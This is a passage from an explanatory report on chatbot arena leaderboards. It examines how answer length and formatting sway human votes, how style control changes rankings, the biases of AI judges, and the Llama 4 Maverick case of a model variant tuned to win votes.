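Benchmarks offer some outside evidence because they score models on fixed tasks without using votes. If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking should match benchmark scores better than the raw ranking does. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for Compar:IA with seven benchmarks. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests. The others cover science questions, mathematics, visual puzzles, programming and mixed tasks.

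The agreement figures are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The "formatting" column adjusts for markdown and emoji, and the "everything" column also adjusts for length and the measures of language.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
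| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for everything lowered it with six. This is only weak evidence against style control, because the interval for every change includes zero. The interval for formatting control on FrontierMath ends exactly at zero. For the Epoch index, formatting control changed the correlation by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054, so the adjustment could have made the ranking slightly better or somewhat worse.

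The correlation fell in all seven comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparisons aren't independent. Seven independent coin tosses would all land the same way only once in 64 tries. Here, many of the same models appear in several comparisons, so a few models that happen to format heavily and score well could lower most of the correlations at once.

The Epoch index also has no matching entries for the models that moved the most, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which changed places on Compar:IA's public ranking. Some people will find the adjusted ranking more believable because GPT-5.3 leads it. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from other evaluations and prior expectations, so it isn't an independent check.

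More models would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle the question, because removing a pure bias can make a ranking agree less with benchmarks. Suppose a model's strength in the votes is the sum of its capability and its appeal to voters' tastes, which varies just as much but is unrelated to capability. Strength would then have a correlation of 0.71 with a perfect test of capability. Now suppose voters also favor bold text for no good reason, and more capable models use more of it, so that the bonus rises point for point with capability. The correlation would rise to 0.89. Removing the bias would lower it to 0.71 again, so the adjustment would look like a mistake.

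Most benchmarks check whether an answer is right and give no credit for a clear explanation. An adjustment that removed the effect of real clarity could therefore move a chatbot ranking closer to benchmark rankings.

The researchers also compared Compar:IA's rankings with Arena's, which come from a different group of voters. Here, controlling for formatting raised the agreement slightly in all four comparisons. With Arena's raw overall ranking, for example, the correlation rose from 0.792 to 0.800 across 49 models. The increases are again too small to distinguish from zero. Even a large increase would show only that the two sites' voters agree, and they could easily share a bias.

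### How closely votes follow capability

Benchmarks can also show whether votes track ability when presentation is held constant. Caoui (2025) studied this in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, with methods economists use to analyse how people choose between products such as cars or breakfast cereals. The study used English-language Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Its main estimates come from 85,257 battles.

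The analysis first uses a regression to estimate a strength for each of 70 models while accounting for length, formatting, readability and tone. A second regression relates these strengths to benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model.

In the simplest version, ten more points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores was associated with a 0.312 increase in log-odds, or about 54 points on Arena's scale. The models in the Artificial Analysis data ranged from 8 to 73 on that index, so capability accounts for large differences in popularity. This is good evidence that arena votes measure much more than style.

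Style effects that remain after controlling for each model's overall strength may still reflect quality. Caoui expects longer answers to be more complete and accurate, and so reads the length coefficient as a mixture of a preference for verbosity and a preference for completeness. Controlling for overall strength doesn't separate the two, because the same model may write more when it has more to say.

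Caoui then estimated that newer models raised the value to users by 38% between July 2024 and July 2025, assuming that users could pick the best model for each question. To see how much of this came from capability, Caoui recalculated the 2025 figure as if every model wrote with the average length, formatting and tone of 2024. With that change, 61% of the rise remained. The other 39% came from changes in presentation. Between the two periods, the average Arena answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the average number of bold passages rose from about 6 to 18.

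| Type of question | Share from capability | Share from presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 29% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 32% |
| Writing | 65% | 35% |
| Information seeking | 60% | 40% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 43% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 44% |

Caoui attributes 39% of the measured benefit to presentation, which doesn't mean that voters got 39% of votes wrong. Economists usually measure a product's value by what people choose, so this framework counts a preference for bold text as a benefit. If bold text fools voters, some of the 39% is not a real benefit. Caoui's method assumes that style preferences reflect quality and can't test that assumption. The split also depends on counting length as presentation, so Caoui ran a further check that counted it as capability.

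The study also gives reasons to doubt that benchmarks are a good measure of how well models handle everyday questions. A higher score on coding benchmarks helped a model with coding and mathematics, but was associated with fewer wins on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. Reasoning models also did worse than their benchmark scores predicted, by about 55 points in the simplest version of the analysis. Caoui suggests that voters disliked waiting for them. However, Arena's data doesn't record waiting times, and Chen and colleagues found that delays caused by congestion had no detectable effect on Compar:IA's votes. Long reasoning may instead raise benchmark scores more than it appeals to people with ordinary questions.

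### Clues inside the votes

Zilinskas and colleagues also looked in Compar:IA's own data for signs that the style effect reflects bias or quality. Models that on average use more bold text, lists and headers tend to have higher ratings. The correlation is 0.60 with raw ratings and still 0.46 after style control.

Either bias or quality would produce a correlation between heavy formatting and high ratings. Voters may have raised the ratings of models that format heavily, or the developers of the best models may also have taught them to organise their answers well. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because the ratings and the formatting preference come from the same votes.

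They then split the models into three tiers by raw rating and fitted the formatting coefficients separately in each. The figures are changes in win odds per standard deviation.

| Models' tier | Bold | Lists | Headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +13.5% | −5.4% | +13.7% |
| Middle | +12.2% | +8.8% | +1.0% |
| Bottom | +20.3% | +13.8% | +10.5% |

If formatting covers up weak content, it should help weak models the most. Bold text and lists fit this pattern, but headers had their largest coefficient in the top tier. The pattern for bold text could also reflect quality, because a weak model may format an answer neatly when it has understood the question and write a few plain lines when it hasn't. Voters who prefer the formatted answers would then be right. The tiers are also unreliable, because formatting may have won a model enough votes to put it in a higher tier.

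In a third check, the change in a model's rating after style control had a correlation of −0.98 with its average formatting, so the models with the heaviest formatting fell furthest. This correlation does not show whether the style effect is bias, because the adjustment produces it by construction and would do so even if all the formatting were useful.

In 7,273 battles, or 5.3% of the total, the raw and adjusted ratings predict different winners. The actual winner had more formatting than the loser in 51.6% of these battles and less in 40.9%. The more formatted answer therefore won more often, but the votes don't show whether it was better.

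### Why an AI judge can't settle it

If a capable AI model judges which of two answers has the better content, its disagreements with human votes can be counted as bias in the votes only if style does not affect the model's judgments.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with Arena's voters on a sample of 5,000 single-message battles. The judges were GPT-4.1, two smaller OpenAI models, a small Llama model and two models built for judging. The researchers assumed that each judge's score for a pair of answers follows the human score, plus a shift for each feature that the judge values more or less than people do. They started with 47 features, such as word count and creativity, and merged those that overlapped.

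The judges and the voters differed significantly on three features. All six judges gave less credit than the voters for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more for bold text. GPT-4.1 was closest to the voters on all three, with shifts of −0.54 for length, −0.32 for creativity and +0.25 for bold. The largest shifts were −2.05 for length, −1.27 for creativity and +0.77 for bold.

Comparing Arena's voters with these judges shows that their tastes differ, but not whose judgement is better. The results would be the same whether the voters overrate length and underrate bold text or the judges do the opposite, so an analyst can't assume that any of the judges is neutral. Using a panel of judges doesn't help much, because all six differed from the voters in the same directions.

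The length result seems to contradict length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose designers assumed that AI judges favor long answers too much. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same shift against length in GPT-4 Turbo, that benchmark's main judge. They attributed the conflict to method, since they compared individual answers and AlpacaEval's designers compared whole models. Both findings can also be true, because a judge can prefer longer answers but less strongly than people do. Removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts would then move them further from human preferences.

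These results are observational, like the arena regressions. The researchers found no significant differences on technical questions when they analyzed them separately, although the smaller samples made differences harder to detect. An AI judge may therefore be fairer on code than on advice or stories.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines how AI models favour their own answers when they act as judges. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the answers in a different style. On their measure, self-preference fell from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 18.7% to 7.2% for the 8B version. Much of the models' apparent preference for their own content was a preference for their own style, though some self-preference remained after every rewrite.

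Judges also react to small details. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), researchers altered only the citations in answers that an AI judge had preferred in both presentation orders. After they shuffled the titles of the cited works, the judges switched to the other answer in at least one of the two orders for 36% to 46% of the items. Wrong publication years had a similar effect. It isn't clear whether the judges noticed that the citations were false or just found them odd. Human judges in the same study, unlike the AI judges, were strongly put off by answers with more citations.

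### Varying presentation while keeping the content

The direct test is to randomly vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same, then compare win rates. Random assignment balances model quality and question difficulty across the versions on average, so any difference in win rate beyond chance comes from the presentation.

In August 2024, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended that arenas run such experiments, and they cited no results from Arena's. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Arena had not published any results.

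The closest test so far is the experiment on answer delivery by Chen and colleagues. Besides comparing identical texts, they used Compar:IA's random draw, which sometimes replaced a freshly written answer with a stored one from the same model to the same prompt. The replacement lowered the answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The stored answers appeared all at once and were almost the same length as the fresh ones. The penalty was 19 points for short answers and 48 for long ones.

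The draw shows that an arena can randomise what voters see during normal use, although here it varied only the delivery, not the markdown or length.

Studies outside the arenas have varied the wording. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions reworded by an AI model. They tended to prefer the reworded versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the original for a substantial share of the texts. This kind of test can't always separate bias from quality. If the new version really is clearer, readers who prefer it aren't making a mistake, even though the content is the same.

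An arena experiment therefore has to answer two questions: whether presentation changes votes, and whether the change makes the votes worse.

Markdown is the easier feature to test. In a small share of ordinary battles, the site would remove the bold, header and list marks from one of the two answers, chosen at random, and keep every word. Voters would still compare two different models and wouldn't notice anything unusual. If formatting makes no difference, the answer that kept its formatting should win 50% of the decisive votes, however strong the models are, because the choice is random. The site would have to leave out answers with tables or code, which can become unreadable without their markup, and exclude the test battles from its ranking.

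The number of votes needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the formatted answer wins 52% of the time instead of 50%, a lead of about 14 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the site needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 decisive votes

Here 1.96 is the cutoff for significance, 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect, 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty vote, and 0.02 is the effect. About 36% of the votes in Arena's public log were ties or "both are bad", so the site would need roughly 7,600 votes in total. The log averages around 100,000 battles a month, so 5% of the traffic would supply enough votes in about six weeks.

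A simpler design would randomly choose whether to format one of the two answers, leave its opponent unchanged, and compare the win rates of the formatted and unformatted answers. It needs 9,800 decisive votes in each group. The total is four times what the more complex design needs because both win rates are uncertain.

These figures are minimums because they assume that every vote is independent. A few very active users cast a large share of Arena's votes, and each person's votes probably reflect the same tastes. Testing narrower questions also takes far more votes. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that formatting should matter more in single-message battles than in longer conversations. Only about 11% of Compar:IA's battles are longer conversations, so detecting a 2-point difference between the two types of battle would take about 49,000 decisive votes, ten times as many as the basic test.

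Length is harder to test, because cutting an answer usually removes information. The solution is to write two longer versions of a short answer, both the same length. One would only repeat and rephrase the original, and the other would add useful facts. Checkers would have to confirm that the padded version contains nothing new. If the padded version gets more votes than the short answer, voters are rewarding length itself. If the version with added facts gets more votes than the padded one, they are rewarding completeness.

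To test whether formatting misleads voters, the site could use questions with known answers and vary both correctness and formatting. If voters choose a wrong answer over a right one more often when the wrong one is formatted, the formatting is misleading them. The site could also compare battles in which both answers are formatted with battles in which neither is. If voters pick the right answer more often when both are formatted, the formatting is helping them judge. Formatting could do both, for example if headings help people find the key claim but also make a false one look authoritative.

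An arena could use the experiment's results in its ranking by replacing the regression's length coefficient with the measured effect of padding. At present the regression estimates that coefficient from votes on answers whose length and quality vary together. If the effect of padding were a fifth of the fitted coefficient, style control should subtract only a fifth as many points for length.

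## Spotting models tuned to win votes

Some models write long, heavily formatted answers by accident, while others do so because their developers know that voters tend to favour such answers. Tuning a model to win votes in this way is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to optimise it.

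Scores at the top are close enough for small changes in style to affect a model's rank. In a copy of the leaderboard from 17 April 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*, the second- and fifth-highest scores are 15 points apart. Arena's length coefficient from the same month is about 41 points per standard deviation. If voters respond to length itself, a developer could gain 15 points by making its answers a little over a third of a standard deviation longer than its rivals'.

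A model can become tuned to win votes without its developers planning it. Training on human preferences moves a model towards the answers people chose, so if they chose longer and friendlier ones, the model learns to write that way.

Tuning also changes what a style coefficient means. If a developer adds length only to win votes, the extra text is probably less useful than an untuned model's, so more of the advantage it brings is bias. Style control should remove that bias, but the regression applies the same length coefficient to tuned and untuned models.

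Style control also removes the incentive to tune a feature only if it measures that feature. Under an adjusted ranking, a developer gains little by making answers longer, but could still gain by training a model to take the user's side, because Arena's style control doesn't measure agreement.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality". Meta released a different version to the public.

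Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently on Arena than on other platforms, even with Meta's recommended instructions. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control on.

Two days after the release, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with their prompts, answers and votes. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoji. Arena acknowledged that style and tone were an important factor, according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. It also said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to test the public version and update its rules.

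By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd. Its answers were more concise and lacked the emoji, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

Meta denied any deception. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this variant also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions, and blamed the models' uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their setups. The Verge noted that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done.

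Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct a few weeks later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in remarks Willison quotes. He said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He concluded that benchmarks like Arena are easy to game and that Meta should pay more attention to how people use its products.

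The case is good evidence that a developer can raise a model's place by tuning it for voters, since Arena's and Meta's accounts and the published answers all support this. It is weaker evidence of how much of the rise came from style, because Meta has not explained what it changed, and the experimental version may also have given more helpful answers. The hosting problems that Al-Dahle described may partly explain the public version's low rank. The 30-place gap may also exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because many models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores.

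Style control moved the experimental version down only three places. It should have fallen much further if length and markdown had explained the whole difference between the two versions. The rest must have come from something the four features miss, such as tone, emoji or the substance of the answers. Sentiment control also lowered the model's rank.

Developers can also do well on Arena with a plainer style. On 27 March 2025, nine days before the Llama 4 release, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and listed "Fewer emojis" among the improvements. The new version took second place on Arena. OpenAI had also changed how the model followed instructions and handled technical problems, so the ranking doesn't show that using fewer emojis helped, but doing so evidently didn't do much harm.

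### Testing many versions in private

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested many versions of its models before the launch. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 in which the anonymous models were asked which company had made them. It counts 27 private versions from Meta, tested in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Developers could see how each version had scored and publish only the one they preferred.

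Choosing the highest of many scores favours versions that were lucky with their voters. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

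The benefit of testing many versions is small, however. Arena estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points from luck after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. If 36% of votes have no winner, as in Arena's public log, and each of those counts as half a win, a score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points.

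Versions may also differ in how much voters like them. Two final candidates that Singh and colleagues submitted for another model scored 1059 and 1097. The table compares the gain from luck, when all versions are equally popular, with the lasting gain when their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure).

| Versions tested | Gain from luck, identical versions | Lasting gain, versions that differ |
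|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 27 | 10 | 39 |
| 50 | 11 | 44 |

New votes remove the gain in the middle column but not the one in the right column, because voters really prefer the chosen version. Singh and colleagues' simulation leaves the size of the lasting gain uncertain. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and Arena objects that the result depends on a spread they chose arbitrarily.

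Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. This is a good answer to the complaint about luck, but it assumes the version voters like best is the best one. Singh and colleagues describe such versions as performing similarly overall but having different strengths, which come from the last stages of training. Those stages also shape how a model writes, so a developer who picks the winner of 27 private tests may mostly be picking the most appealing style. Outsiders can't check this for Llama 4 because the scores of Meta's 27 versions are not public.

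### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena conversations improves a model's results. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also evaluated the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

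| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, which would have been worth about 200 points if the judge had been a crowd of voters. The MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena.

Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, not Arena's voters. The objection matters for style in particular, because AI judges reward length less and bold text more than Arena's voters do. The experiment therefore can't show how many points a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

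The comparison also doesn't show that the copies learned a style. They may have learned to format answers the way Arena users like, or they may have become better at the kinds of question those users ask, some of which come up repeatedly. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. MMLU can't separate these explanations, since it doesn't test writing or open-ended questions. Measuring the length and formatting of the three copies' answers, and repeating the comparison with style control, would have helped.

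### Unequal access

Much of the dispute about *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about fairness between companies and has little to do with style. Singh and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, that Arena showed some companies' models up to ten times as often as others', and that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models. More battles give a developer more examples of what users ask.

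Arena replied that all developers can test as many versions as its system can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The two sides differ little on the share of data going to open models. Arena's figure is 40.9%, and Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

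A company that can test 27 versions has more chances to find the style voters prefer than a university lab that tests one. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to a small number of versions at a time, for example three. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison asked for a note beside each top model showing how many versions its developer had tried. He was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this kind of cherry-picking.

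### What Arena's rules now require

Arena has adopted some of these ideas. Since September 2025, if it tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. This deals with the gain from luck.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also address the Llama 4 case. A developer who wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. An older version of the rules, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from late 2025, listed only models that were already public and had no such clause.

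Developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena does not promise to publish how many. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with them. The rules don't forbid tuning a model for votes, as long as the developer releases that same model. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick to everyone, it would have met this requirement.

A developer can also change a model's style without retraining it by writing a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. Under the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers could choose a system prompt for a public model. The current version no longer mentions this but doesn't forbid it. A system prompt that asks for detailed, well-structured answers could raise a model's Arena score, while customers who use the model without it would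 get plainer answers.

Arena's changelog reports no 2026 case like Llama 4's. But it mostly records new models and changes of method, and Arena lists retired models separately, so the changelog isn't a complete record of rule-breaking.

### A large fall under style control

A model tuned for votes should lose more points than its rivals when a ranking controls for length, markdown and tone. The experimental Maverick and Grok 3 both did.

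But any model that formats heavily will fall, whatever its developer intended, so Mistral Medium 2508's 26-place fall on Compar:IA isn't evidence that Mistral tuned it for the site's voters.

Style control can also miss a model tuned for votes, because the model will hardly fall if its advantage comes from something the regression doesn't measure. Anyone relying on style control alone in April 2025 would have thought Maverick was the fifth-best model available.

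A sudden change in a developer's style is a more specific clue. If a developer's new model writes much longer answers than its previous one but scores barely better on other tests, the developer may have been training for votes. Answers on Arena have been getting longer in general, so the increase should be compared with the increase in other models released at the same time.

### A variant with a different name

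A leaderboard label should match a model that people can use. "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" did not, as its name showed. Readers can look for words such as "experimental", "preview" and "chat", then check whether the developer offers a model with exactly that name. They can also send the public model some prompts from published battles and compare its answers with the ranked version's for length, formatting and emoji.

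Most unusual model names are harmless. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five versions of a model called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" to its text ranking. The name resembles Maverick's, but it isn't evidence that Amazon offers customers a different model. Companies also sell chat and reasoning versions of a model as separate products, and may reasonably want a score for each.

An ordinary name can also leave it unclear which model voters judged. Arena ranked a model as "grok-4-fast" for eleven weeks before renaming it "grok-4-fast-chat" in December 2025 to make clear which variant it was. Some names refer to whichever version is newest. According to Willison, OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" tended to change without warning, so a developer using it might get a different model from the one voters had judged. Even the same model can write differently on two services if one adds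 its own system prompt.

### Better results in votes than on tests

If a model does much better in votes than on tasks with checkable answers, its developer may have improved how it writes more than what it can do. Singh and colleagues' small models showed this pattern when the share of Arena data in their training data increased.

A comparison of votes and test scores has to use the same version of a model, which was easy to get wrong with Llama 4 Maverick. Meta put an experimental version on Arena, where it came second. Artificial Analysis gave the standard version 49 points on its index of standard tests, close to GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standard version came 32nd in the Arena votes, so it did better on tests than with voters. Pairing its test score with the experimental version's second place makes Maverick look somewhat better in votes than on tests.

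Test scores also depend partly on presentation. Artificial Analysis initially marked Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong if they came in the form "The best answer is A". Accepting that wording raised Scout's index from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Someone comparing Scout's votes with its first index score would have overestimated the gap between its popularity and its test performance.

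Votes and tests may also cover different skills. On a test of understanding long stories, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions about 120,000-token texts correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena's voters could hardly notice this weakness because the site then limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English. A model can therefore be popular on Arena and bad at long documents without any tuning for votes. The most informative tests for spotting tuning resemble what Arena users ask, such as short coding and mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

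## Estimating how much of one model's score is presentation

Style control also makes it possible to estimate how many points a model owes to the way it writes, but only relative to another model. Because only differences between scores are meaningful, the method can be used to estimate how much of a 76-point lead comes from presentation, but not how much of a score of 1,500 does.

### Splitting a gap

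Averaging the style-controlled regression over the two models' battles and converting the result to points gives

raw gap ≈ adjusted gap + 173.7 × (sum over all features of style coefficient × average style difference)

Everything after the plus sign is the presentation part. The formula closely reproduces the raw gap for the constructed pair from earlier, in which model A writes the longer answer 90% of the time. A's answers are on average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 standard deviations longer than B's, and the length coefficient is 0.245, so the presentation part is 173.7 × 0.245 × 0.8, or about 34 points. Adding the adjusted gap of 42.5 gives 76.5, compared with a true raw gap of 76.2. The small error arises because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

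The contributions of several features are summed. The next example combines the coefficients that LMSYS fitted in 2024 with hypothetical style differences between two models, X and Y.

| Feature | Coefficient | X's average lead, in standard deviations | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.6 | 26.0 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
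| Total | | | 34.7 |

If X leads Y by 50 points in the raw ranking, about 35 of those points are associated with presentation and 15 remain. X would then win about 52% of battles against Y, instead of 57%, if their answers always matched in style.

The average style difference has to come from the individual battles, not from each model's average answer. Suppose A writes 100 tokens in one battle and 900 in another, while B writes 300 both times. A averages 500 tokens and B 300, but Arena's formula gives −0.5 for the first battle and +0.5 for the second, so the average style difference is zero.

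Where a site publishes both rankings, nobody needs the coefficients. Subtracting the adjusted gap from the raw gap gives the presentation part directly.

This estimate has the same limits as style control. It leaves out points won through features outside the regression, such as tone or agreement, and it treats every model's extra length alike. It also doesn't show how much of the presentation part voters were right to award. Nor can a developer use it to forecast the effect of shortening A's answers. If cutting them to B's length removed things that users needed, A might lose more than 34 points.

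### Rank changes in 2024 and 2026

Readers usually see the effect of style control as a change in rank. LMSYS published these changes for Arena in August 2024, including separate results when controlling only for length or only for markdown.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
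| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models start in sixth place because Arena let models share a rank at the time. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell, and Claude 3 Opus rose.

Claude 3 Opus rose further with a control for markdown alone than with controls for both markdown and length, although length had by far the larger coefficient. Leaving out length inflates the markdown coefficients, so the adjustment raises a model that uses little markdown too much. Adding length probably removed some of that excess.

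The moves were larger on Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these positions on the live site on 27 July 2026, when it ranked 112 models.

| Model | Style control off | Style control on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the site's adjustment for length and formatting was on or off, so the length and formatting it adjusts for don't explain this surprising result.

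### The answer depends on the features

In the research data, Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking twice, once for formatting alone and once for formatting, length and language together. A plus sign in the table means the model rose.

| Model | Formatting only | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | +18 | +43 |
| o4-mini | +13 | +28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −19 | −48 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | −21 | −33 |
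| Mistral Small 2603 | −24 | −35 |

The second column uses about 7% fewer battles, which is unlikely to explain differences this large. GPT-5.3 tends to write concisely, so it gains again when the regression adjusts for length as well as markdown. Of the 116 models, 36 moved by at least ten places under the full adjustment.

The full adjustment includes vocabulary variety, which may not be presentation. Someone who regards vocabulary as part of an answer's content should prefer a narrower adjustment, and someone who thinks answers are longer mainly because they are more complete might adjust only for formatting. Comparisons with outside benchmarks were too uncertain to show which version is best. GPT-5.3 therefore rises by between 18 and 43 places, depending on what counts as presentation.

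The live site's figures aren't directly comparable with these. Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Medium 2508 down 13 places in the research data. It fell 26 places on the live site, which also adjusts for length, counts more votes and includes ties.

### Why two similar rankings disagree about one model

In the Compar:IA study, adjusting for style can move a model dozens of places even though the raw and adjusted ratings are highly correlated, because scores are bunched together in the middle of the ranking. The correlation is 0.985 when only formatting is controlled for. On a smaller set of battles, it is 0.967 with formatting control alone and 0.931 with all features included.

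A correlation shows how far models typically deviate from the overall pattern, relative to the spread of ratings. At a correlation of 0.985, the typical deviation is √(1 − 0.985²), or about 17% of the ratings' standard deviation. At 0.931 it is about 37%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one standard deviation near the centre covers roughly 46 of the 116 models, so a typical deviation there is worth about 8 places at 0.985 and 17 at 0.931. Among 116 models, a few should deviate by two or three times as much, or 16 to 24 places at 0.985 and 34 to 51 at 0.931. The largest moves in the study were 24 and 48 places, respectively.

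Arena scores are similarly bunched. In the style-controlled text ranking of 18 November 2026, the model in 20th place has 1,487 points and the one in 60th has 1,464, a difference of 23 points. The top ten span 29 points. Losing 15 points would move the first-place model to about third and the 20th-place model to about 48th.

The share of a lead that comes from presentation varies just as much. In the example of X and Y, presentation was worth 35 points, or 70% of a 50-point lead. The same 35 points would be 35% of a 100-point raw lead and 175% of a 20-point one. In the last case, X would be behind Y if their styles matched. The presentation part is negative for a model that writes more plainly than its rivals.

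Averages over many votes don't show how much of one model's score comes from presentation. Liu notes that style features leave about 96% of the variation in Arena voters' preferences unexplained. But a feature can be worth dozens of points and still barely help to predict single votes, as in the constructed pair, so this doesn't mean that presentation makes up 4% of a model's score. Caoui's figure of 39% is also an average, covering a year's growth in value across the whole market.

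### Arena's two text rankings in autumn 2026

The table compares five leading models in Arena's raw text ranking of 27 October 2026 and its style-controlled ranking of 18 November. Each cell gives the rank, the rank spread in brackets and the score.

| Model | Raw, 27 October | Style-controlled, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1 (1–2), 1526 | 2 (1–3), 1522 |
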